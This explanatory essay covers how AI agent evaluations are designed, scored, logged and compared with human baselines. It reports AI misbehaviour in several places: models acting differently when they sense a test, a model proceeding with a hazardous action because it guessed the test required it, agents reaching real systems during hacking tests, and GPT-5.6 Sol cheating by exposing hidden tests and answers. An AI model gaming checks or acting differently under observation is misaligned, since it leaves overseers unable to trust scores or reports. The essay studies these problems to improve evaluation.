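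These practices are mainly meant to prevent harm, but several also make scores more trustworthy. A list of permitted websites stops an agent from looking up answers, and a single-use environment stops one trial from affecting another. But the guidance is voluntary. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

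### When a system recognises the test

A closed environment creates a different problem, because the agent may notice that nothing in it is real, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which threatens external validity. The refund agent might check every receipt twice when the dates are a year old and the customers never reply, then take less care with live claims. The measured error rate, though correct for the test, would then be lower than the rate in everyday use.

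Experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in an evaluation. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

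*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, looked for signs that models suspected a test in their visible reasoning on hazardous tasks. It found these signs in 19% of episodes when models gave a single response and in 6% when they acted, saw the result and acted again. Most of the episodes with these signs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24% of its episodes with these signs and in 39% of its episodes without them.

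If suspicion caused that whole difference and occurred in a fifth of episodes, the test would show unsafe behaviour 36% of the time, compared with 39% in real use. This modest error would grow if the model became suspicious more often. But suspicion may not be the cause, since the most obviously dangerous tasks might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Awareness also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it went ahead with the pour because it guessed that the test required a completed one.

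A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. *SayDo* found no sign of awareness in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, but a summary can omit a passing suspicion, and a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. The GPT models in that study returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in open models, the ability to detect a test was only weakly linked to a change in behaviour. It studied that change in depth in only one model, so it is uncertain how strong the link is in others.

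A protocol should therefore report how many runs had visible reasoning, how many of those showed suspicion, and the results for runs with and without suspicion. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but this sometimes conflicts with other parts of the protocol, such as isolation, which removes real customers and websites. Rules against cheating can also reveal that the model is being tested, as when CAISI's revised instructions warn a model that its "attempt will be judged a failure" if it uses the wrong method. For a dangerous ability, safe isolation has to come before realism. The refund agency has an easier option because its clerks can check the agent's first few thousand live claims and compare the error rate with the one from the test.

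### What the records should hold

Many of these faults were found only because someone had kept detailed records. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 hacking test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media. A table of average scores would not have shown these incidents.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log of an agent's run into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider. The execution is each step the agent takes, including any visible reasoning, tool calls, and the replies or error messages it gets back. The outputs are its final answer and the grading, including the marking instructions and the scorer's decision. If evaluators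 keep only the final answer, they can't tell whether an agent failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke.

Tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues cite. In their own case study, they examined the airline part of τ-bench, in which a second model plays the customer. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the rate at which leading agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task by nearly 50%, making the agents look much less reliable than they were.

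Logs can also lower confidence in a good score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one agent supplied with the official τ-bench software had a prompt that included real test items as worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after running the agent, and removed its results. Kirgis and colleagues also describe agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An error rate alone would not show how large such mistakes were.

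Nobody can read thousands of long logs, so evaluators increasingly use other models to search them. CAISI found that its reviewing models did better when given the intended solution and examples of what to look for. It began with settings that flagged too many cases, had people check them, and then refined the instructions. It also combined the verdicts of several models. A search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that nothing went wrong, and CAISI calls its own figures lower bounds for this reason.

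The log needs to identify the exact conditions of the run. SC Media suggests asking a testing company what would happen if it discovered in three months that it had misconfigured a harness. The company should be able to say whether your test used that configuration. Epoch AI can do this for its own evaluations because it links each one to the exact version of the code. It also publishes the prompt, response and score for every question.

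*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that everyone who publishes benchmark results should release item-level data. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry separates the original question from the version the model received and records the model's settings. With such data, outsiders can look for questions that strong models get wrong more often than weak ones, a sign that the answer key may be wrong. They can also check whether a model improved across the whole test or only on a few leaked questions.

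Publishing the test items makes future contamination more likely. NIST suggests sharing logs for a representative subset and keeping the rest hidden. The refund agency's claims also contain customers' names and purchases, which is another reason not to publish them. The agency could release the mark, the kind of claim and the amount in dispute for every trial, and let an independent auditor read the full logs on its premises.

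## How does an output become a score?

Suppose the refund agent settles 2,000 old claims, and a program checks the amount of each payment but not whether it went to the right person. The program marks 40 settlements as wrong, so the reported error rate is 2% and the agency prepares to drop review. If the program catches only half of all wrong settlements, the agent made 80 mistakes and its actual error rate is 4%. At that rate, letting it work alone would cost $120,000 a year more than keeping the clerks.

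The scorer marks each output, evaluators combine the marks from repeated trials on the same item, and then they combine the item scores into a headline number. The protocol needs a rule for each of these three steps, because a different rule can change the headline number even when the outputs stay the same.

### Marking one output

| Scorer | How it passes bad work | How it fails good work | A useful check |
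|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The agent lists every possible answer, and one of them matches. | A correct answer has different wording, or the key is wrong. | People work out a sample of the answers again. |
| Program tests | The tests check too little. | The tests demand a detail that the instructions never mentioned. | Evaluators run a known correct solution and an agent that does nothing. |
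| People with a rubric (written marking criteria) | A confident explanation hides a mistake. | Two markers read the same criterion differently. | Two people mark the same outputs separately. |
| Judging model | It accepts an empty or long-winded answer. | It rejects an unusual but correct one. | People mark a sample without seeing its verdicts. |

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, marking and reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had faults in their marking, seven had faults in their tasks, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

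Some of the faults let a useless agent score well. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The scorer checks that the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. The refund agency would have the same problem if 30% of its test claims deserved no refund, because an agent that crashed on every claim would score 30%.

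SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any tasks.

These two figures show what a useless agent could score, and real agents' scores may have been much less inflated. For KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that agents had written. The scorer had tested each program on different numbers but never on data with a different shape or memory layout, and it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points. Faults can also lower scores. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed, lowering one leading agent's score by 28 points.

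Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. For one kind of attack, its scorer searched the log for a command that makes a database pause and gave credit if it found one, even if the database never ran the command. Correcting this lowered the measured success rate by about 33 points.

Evaluators can easily find many of these faults before the real test by running an agent that does nothing, one that gives every possible answer, and a solution known to be right. Keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach also helps. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark that follows the checklist, agents try to improve published scientific models, and a separate agent computes the score on data they can't see. An auditing agent, which the researchers validated against human judgment, then searches each run for attempts to game the evaluation.

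### An audit of SWE-bench Pro

In SWE-bench Pro, agents add features to real software, and hidden tests check the results. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

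An automated filter compared each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were flawed. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 (34.1%) to be flawed.

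The flaws fall into four categories:

- Overly strict tests require a particular way of writing the code that the instructions don't mention.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.
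- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass.

The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases. The Decoder presents this as general agreement, but OpenAI's figure is about which category of flaw a task had, not how often the reviews agreed that a task was broken.

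The first three flaws make scores too low and the fourth makes them too high, but they don't simply cancel out. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Weak tests could account for many of those passes. Others may have come from models that had been exposed to the original code and could reproduce the hidden details.

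OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark. The Decoder reports that its coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on other tests. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole benchmark, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that required details such as exact class names. That is broadly consistent with OpenAI's result, since tasks with weak tests are broken but still solvable. OpenAI's reviewers looked only at the flagged tasks, so its audit can't show how many of the other 445 have flaws the filter missed.

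### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

Evaluators who know how often a scorer errs can correct the score without marking everything again. At the refund agency, let e be the agent's true error rate. The scorer's sensitivity, s, is the share of wrong settlements that it catches, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct settlements that it marks as wrong. The observed error rate, o, is then

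o = s × e + f × (1 − e).

Solving for e gives

e = (o − f) / (s − f).

If the observed error rate is 2% and the scorer has a sensitivity of 50% and no false alarms, the true rate is 4%. If the scorer also marks 1% of correct settlements as wrong, the true rate is only about 2%, and the agency should drop review after all. The 1% matters because nearly all the settlements are correct, so it amounts to almost 20 claims.

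Epidemiologists have long used this correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models used as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. The correction requires that the scorer flags wrong outputs more often than right ones, that its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in the evaluation as in the sample used to measure them, and that the human marks in that sample are right.

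*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this procedure. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (97%). At these rates, if it labelled 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. The researchers applied the rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs of comments by two human reviewers, although the 164 pairs included none of that kind. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

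The refund agency can validate its scorer by having clerks mark a random sample of settlements. The sample has to include settlements the scorer passed, or the clerks won't find the errors it missed. The clerks also shouldn't see the scorer's verdict before they mark a settlement. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judging model to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. The paper acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the model's verdict and so drew them towards it.

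Evaluators should count the two kinds of error separately. In the same study, the judging model made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other. Its overall rate was off by only four points because most of the mistakes cancelled out, but they might not cancel out on another set of items.

Rare cases are harder to correct for. On one catalogue of films, people had found only 3 recommendations that weren't in the catalogue, barely enough to measure how the judging model handled such cases. Three of the four corrected results came out below zero. Wrong settlements at the refund agency are also rare. Suppose its clerks mark 500 claims and find 20 wrong settlements, of which the scorer caught 10. A scorer with a sensitivity of 50% could easily have caught 7 or 13 by chance, and the corrected error rate would then be 5.7% or 3.1%.

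The clerks' marks alone give an estimate of 4% (20 of 500), and adding the scorer may not make it more precise. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judging model gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human marks used directly. They assume that the model can mark unlimited outputs at almost no cost. By their formula, if the true error rate is 3%, the model has to be right about 97% of the time on both correct and wrong settlements. The required accuracy is much lower when about half of the outputs are wrong.

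On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judging models tested was accurate enough, so human marks alone were more precise. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The agency would probably do better to have clerks mark more claims and to use the judging model to find errors worth studying.

It could also combine the two kinds of marks with prediction-powered inference, which the International Network suggests for judging models. In its simplest form, this method adjusts the human marks for any difference between the sample and the full test. Suppose clerks find errors in 3.6% of the sample, while the judging model flags 2.2% of the sample and 2.0% of the whole test. The sample seems slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate falls by 0.2 percentage points to 3.4%.

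### Reusing a correction for another system

Human marks are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a scorer's mistakes on one system and reuse the result for every system they test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if a new system makes more or fewer errors than the first, but fails if its errors are easier or harder for the scorer to spot.

For example, suppose vendor A's agent gets 3% of claims wrong, mostly through bad arithmetic, and the scorer catches 80% of its errors. Vendor B's agent gets 4% wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the scorer catches only 40% of them. The observed error rates are 2.4% for A and 1.6% for B. If the agency divides both by the 80% catch rate it measured on A, it estimates 3% for A and 2% for B, and buys B's agent even though it makes more errors.

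Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. He compared two small models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject exam, and measured each judging model's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On the biology questions, one judging model scored 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3. When one comparison applied the same correction to both models, the better model came out worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

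He recommends checking the judge's quality separately for each system before using the same correction for all of them. In his simulations, a version of prediction-powered inference with separate human marks for each system performed much better. But Lee and colleagues show that this method becomes biased if the share of correct outputs differs between the human-marked sample and the test. The agency avoids both problems if it can draw a fresh random sample from each agent's own test.

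The correction can also show that estimates of the scorer's error rates are wrong. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had a judging model re-mark attempts at 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the official tests had accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, even a perfect model would score 76%, and the correction would turn the best reported score of 80.3% into an impossible 106%. The rates therefore can't hold for that model on the full benchmark, though they may still be roughly right for the 30 tasks and ten model configurations that Datacurve examined.

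### Combining several attempts

If each attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Evaluators use pass@k to mean the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. For an agent with a 50% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five is 97%, and the chance of five successes is 3%. A report could truthfully give the agent's success rate as 97%, 50% or 3%, depending on the scoring rule.

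The official worried about cyberattacks should look at the 97%, provided that failed attempts don't alert the defenders. The refund agency needs the 50%. The 3% would matter to an office whose agent files the same report every weekday, because it is the share of weeks the agent would complete without a failure.

Evaluators can't calculate these figures from the average success rate across items. An average of 50% could mean that the agent has an even chance on every item, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. In the second case, the chance of at least one success in five attempts and the chance of five successes are both 50%. Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each item and then average the results.

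If they ran n trials on an item and c succeeded, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success. With three successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula gives 83%, and with so few trials that formula is too low on average.

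A published score should come with the number of trials and the rule for combining them. Epoch AI, for example, reports DeepSWE results as pass@1, averaged over four runs of all 113 tasks, and also includes the pass@4 rate in its data.

Evaluators can also score the majority vote of several runs. The agency might run its agent three times on each claim and pay the amount that at least two runs agree on. The cheap set-up gets 3.6% of claims wrong, and voting would reduce that to about 0.4% if the errors were independent. But if the agent misreads the same receipts every time, the rate would stay at 3.6%. Evaluators should score the vote only if the agency will also use it on live claims.

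### From items to a headline number

The last step is to combine the results for all the items. The International Network suggests choosing a statistic that fits the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for assessing risk. The refund agency can use the average error rate only because it has put an average price on errors. If one wrong settlement in a thousand could cost $100,000, the agency should also report the largest loss.

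Combining different qualities into one number is riskier. Suppose the agency averages accuracy with a politeness score out of 100. An agent that settles 98% of claims correctly and scores 70 for politeness gets 84, while one that settles 94% correctly and scores 90 gets 92. The second agent ranks higher, although its errors cost $18 a claim and the first agent's cost $6. The agency should set a minimum for politeness and then choose on cost.

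A headline number can also come from a fitted curve, as METR's 50% time horizon does. For the strongest models, the time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores a few very long tasks.

### When the system cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

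METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. The first figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

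A model's success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they drop those runs, and 80% if they count cheating as success.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the score is meant to measure how often the model does the work it was given. A customer who asks for working software gets nothing useful from a program that only fools the tests. The rule also removes any reward for cheating. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the rule can understate its ability.

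Dropping runs in which a model cheated avoids guessing what it would have done otherwise, and would be fair if cheating were unrelated to task difficulty. But a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck, and dropping those runs would then remove likely failures and make it look more capable. In METR's case, dropping runs also left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

The case for counting cheating as success is strongest in security testing. An attacker doesn't follow rules, and finding a flaw in a test environment takes some of the same skills as breaking into a real system. The argument is much weaker for METR's measure, because a real software project usually has no hidden answer to steal. Finding a hidden answer in ten minutes doesn't show that a model can do a task that takes a person a whole day.

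If the model had been unable to cheat in those six runs, it could have succeeded in anywhere from none to all of them, so its honest success rate would be between 20% and 80%. Even 20% could be too high if evaluators mistook some cheating for honest success.

METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The result depended too much on how METR detected and treated cheating, and the highest figure was far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the standard figure partly reflects those choices.

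METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

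A protocol should choose its rule for scoring cheating before the test, and the report should give the number of cheating runs and the result under all three rules. Suppose the refund agent makes 40 errors in 2,000 claims and copies the clerk's old decision in another 12. Its error rate is 2.6% if copying counts as an error and about 2% under the other two rules, so the agency can drop review whichever rule it uses. With 30 copied decisions, counting copying as an error would give a rate of 3.5%. Whether to drop review would then depend on the rule, so the agency should remove the old decisions and rerun those 30 claims.

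## What is the score compared with?

The refund agency has so far compared its agent's error rate with 3%, a threshold that assumes clerks catch every wrong settlement they review. Suppose it tests this by slipping 200 settlements that it knows to be wrong into the clerks' ordinary work, and they catch 120 of them, or 60%. Review still costs $9 a claim but now prevents only 60% of the losses from errors, so it pays when

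0.6 × 300e > 9, that is, when e > 9/(0.6 × 300) = 5%.

With the cheaper set-up, the agent gets 3.6% of claims wrong, so under the 3% threshold the agency would have kept its clerks. But review costs $9 a claim, and the errors it misses cost another $4.32, for a total of $13.32. If the agent works alone, its errors cost $10.80 a claim, so dropping review would save about $100,000 a year. The agent and its score are the same as before, so the decision changes only because the agency knows more about its clerks.

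The new threshold is an estimate. With 200 planted errors, the 95% interval for the clerks' catch rate is about 53% to 67%, which puts the threshold between 4.5% and 5.7%. Clerks can also introduce errors, and if they turned one correct settlement in a hundred into a wrong one, the threshold would rise to about 6.6%. Review would still be worth its cost for any kind of claim that the agent gets wrong more often than the threshold, which probably includes contested claims.

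### Which baseline answers which question?

Suppose the agency collects error rates for several alternatives to letting the agent work alone, which gives 3.6%:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A program that refuses every claim | Does the agent do anything useful? | 70% |
| The vendor's earlier version | Has the product improved? | 8% |
| Clerks working without AI | Is the agent more accurate than the people who used to do the job? | 6% |
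| Current practice, with a clerk checking the agent | What would change if the agency dropped review? | 1.4% |
| Clerks using the agent as an assistant | Would the agent be more useful as a tool for clerks? | 2% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that its agent makes 40% fewer errors than clerks do, even though dropping review would multiply errors by 2.5. The agency is deciding whether to drop review, so it needs the comparison with current practice, along with the costs.

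Chance is the simplest baseline and matters most on multiple-choice tests. If a model reliably answers a share k of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 40% therefore corresponds to reliably answering only 20% of the questions.

A comparison with an earlier or rival model is informative only if both models were tested fairly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, notes that companies have sometimes compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. The refund agency could make a similar mistake by comparing the new agent's 3.6% with an 8% that the old version got on different claims. It should run both versions on the same claims.

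### What does "human level" mean?

McCaslin and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper by Wei and others to criticise reports that describe a model as "above human average" without specifying how expert the people were. The conditions under which people took the test can also change the result.

Suppose the agency's 6% error rate for unaided clerks came from three clerks who settled 50 claims each. They made nine errors in 150 claims, so the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 11% and includes the agent's 3.6%. The interval would be wider if it allowed for differences between clerks. If one clerk had an error rate of 2% and the other two had 8%, the agent would beat the average clerk but not the best one.

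The clerks might also have done better with ten more minutes per claim, or with the searchable rulebook they normally use. Paying them by the claim would reward speed, while a bonus for accuracy would encourage them to check their work. If the 6% came from last year's appeals, it would cover mostly contested claims. An agent tested on the ordinary mix of claims could then look better than the clerks just because its claims were easier.

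STREAM calls for most of this information. A report that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how the evaluators recruited them, how they performed statistically, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the evaluators drew out their performance. The last requirement matches the one for models, because boredom or bad instructions can lower people's scores below what they are capable of, just as a poor prompt can lower a model's.

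An unfair comparison between a system and people doesn't show which is better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined language benchmarks on which researchers had claimed superhuman results. It found problems in the data and scoring that favoured systems over people or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, and no basis for claiming the opposite. The models it discussed are long out of date, but claiming that a much stronger model is superhuman still requires a fair comparison.

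### How reliable are METR's human times?

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), uses the time humans take to complete tasks as its unit of measurement, so an error in those times changes the models' results.

METR paid people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. It then recorded each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Suppose five people attempt a task, two finish in 4 and 6 hours, and three run out of time. The recorded length is √(4 × 6), or about 4.9 hours, although most of the people couldn't finish in eight. Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter and would lower the models' horizons.

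Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those peers work faster than typical programmers, their times make tasks look shorter, which again lowers the horizons. People unfamiliar with a piece of software would take longer than those who maintain it, which would raise the horizons.

For most of its longest tasks, METR estimates how long humans take instead of measuring it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the January update increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and estimated the rest. It also revised the time estimates for 26 tasks in the suite, half of which had changed definitions too.

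Under METR's formula, a model's chance of success depends on the ratio of task length to the model's horizon. If every task were half as long as METR recorded, every horizon would also be half as long. If only the estimated times for long tasks were wrong, and were double the true times, a 12-hour horizon might fall towards 6 hours, while an older model's one-hour horizon, which depends mainly on shorter tasks, would hardly move. METR's trend would then overstate the rate of progress, or understate it if the long-task estimates were too low.

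METR calculates its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs, which doesn't capture an error that all the estimated times share. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers the related problem that a task's difficulty for a model may not match the time a person needs. METR was unsure how allowing for this would change its results, but thought it relatively unlikely to move them outside the existing intervals. This is only modestly reassuring for the strongest models, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to contain a twofold error.

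METR also estimated the human times for the far longer tasks in its November update, so the longest horizons may now depend even more on estimates. In a comparison that needed no timing, METR had models and people score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse, according to Newsroom America.

### Measuring what AI adds to people's abilities

Human uplift studies measure how much more people can do with an AI than without it, which is what an official worried about misuse wants to know. These studies usually assign people at random to a group with the AI or a control group without it. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates, or their ratio. If 10% of the control group and 15% of the AI group complete a task, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

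*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts about the 16 human uplift studies they had run or were running. Some studies gave the control group only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provided human experts or alternative software. An AI that adds a lot to a search engine may add very little to an expert's advice, so a study needs to report what its control group could use.

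It is hard to keep control groups from using AI. One expert noted that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug elsewhere, but people told to use only the internet can easily open a chatbot. Researchers can block websites on the computers they supply, or let participants admit afterwards to breaking the rules without penalty. Participants also know whether they have the AI, so their expectations can affect the result.

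Researchers also can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and skills may differ. People's skill with AI also changes. An expert at an AI company said that a complete novice might show little uplift today but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. An official therefore can't predict from a study of current performance alone what people will be able to do two years after a release.

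### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests). The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

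The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but it uses much more of the data.

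Other results also pointed towards a modest benefit. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

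The trial was too small to rule out important effects. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the control group did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the core tasks, the same statistical model estimated that the success rate with AI was 1.32 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That implies a success rate of about 9% with AI, with a range from 4.5% to 15.5%. Because the range includes 10%, an official who would restrict a model at that rate couldn't make a confident decision from this result.

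Hong and colleagues' control group seems to have mostly avoided AI. Four of its 76 members reported occasional use, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions. However, the group with AI access began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, then gained GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. The study therefore measured the effect of access to a changing set of models, and most of it took place before GPT-5 was available.

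The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions can overstate how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Models had already outperformed experts on several such benchmarks. But the trial can't show that models released in late 2026 give little help, or that more practised users would get little help from the older models. The paper warns against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants worked on separate tasks rather than a complete project.

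### When the baseline moves

Researchers running a new trial with newer models would also have to decide what the control group can use. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in search engines, so their control group had a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use. A new trial could instead give the control group last year's models, to measure what a new release adds to the tools people already have.

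Comparing a new model with current tools suits a decision about one release, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose novices succeed 1.2 times as often with each new model as with its predecessor. No single release looks alarming, but after six releases novices succeed about three times as often. One expert in Paskov and colleagues' study called this a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid it by using two control groups, one with current tools and one with a fixed set of older tools without AI. This requires more participants, and repeating the study for every new model is harder than rerunning a benchmark.

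Standards for these studies are still developing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines adapted from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence) announces the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, released on 24 November 2026 for comment until 22 February. The draft extends NIST's guidance from automated benchmarks to tests of what people can do with AI.

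### When a cheaper baseline will do

One objection to expert baselines is that they cost too much. Having three people attempt each of METR's 26 untimed long tasks would cost about $187,000, assuming 16 hours per attempt and pay of $150 an hour. Some attempts would fail, and METR would have to pay again whenever it added tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose study recruited law students because lawyers were too expensive.

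Evaluators don't always need that much precision, because the decision may be the same for every plausible baseline. The refund agency's threshold is at least 3% however many errors its clerks catch, so an agent with a 1.95% error rate can work alone, and the agency doesn't need to test its clerks. With a 3.6% error rate, review is worthwhile only if the clerks catch more than 83% of errors. Fifty planted errors would have been enough to settle this. If the clerks had caught 30 of them, the interval for their catch rate would have run from about 46% to 72%, which is entirely below 83%.

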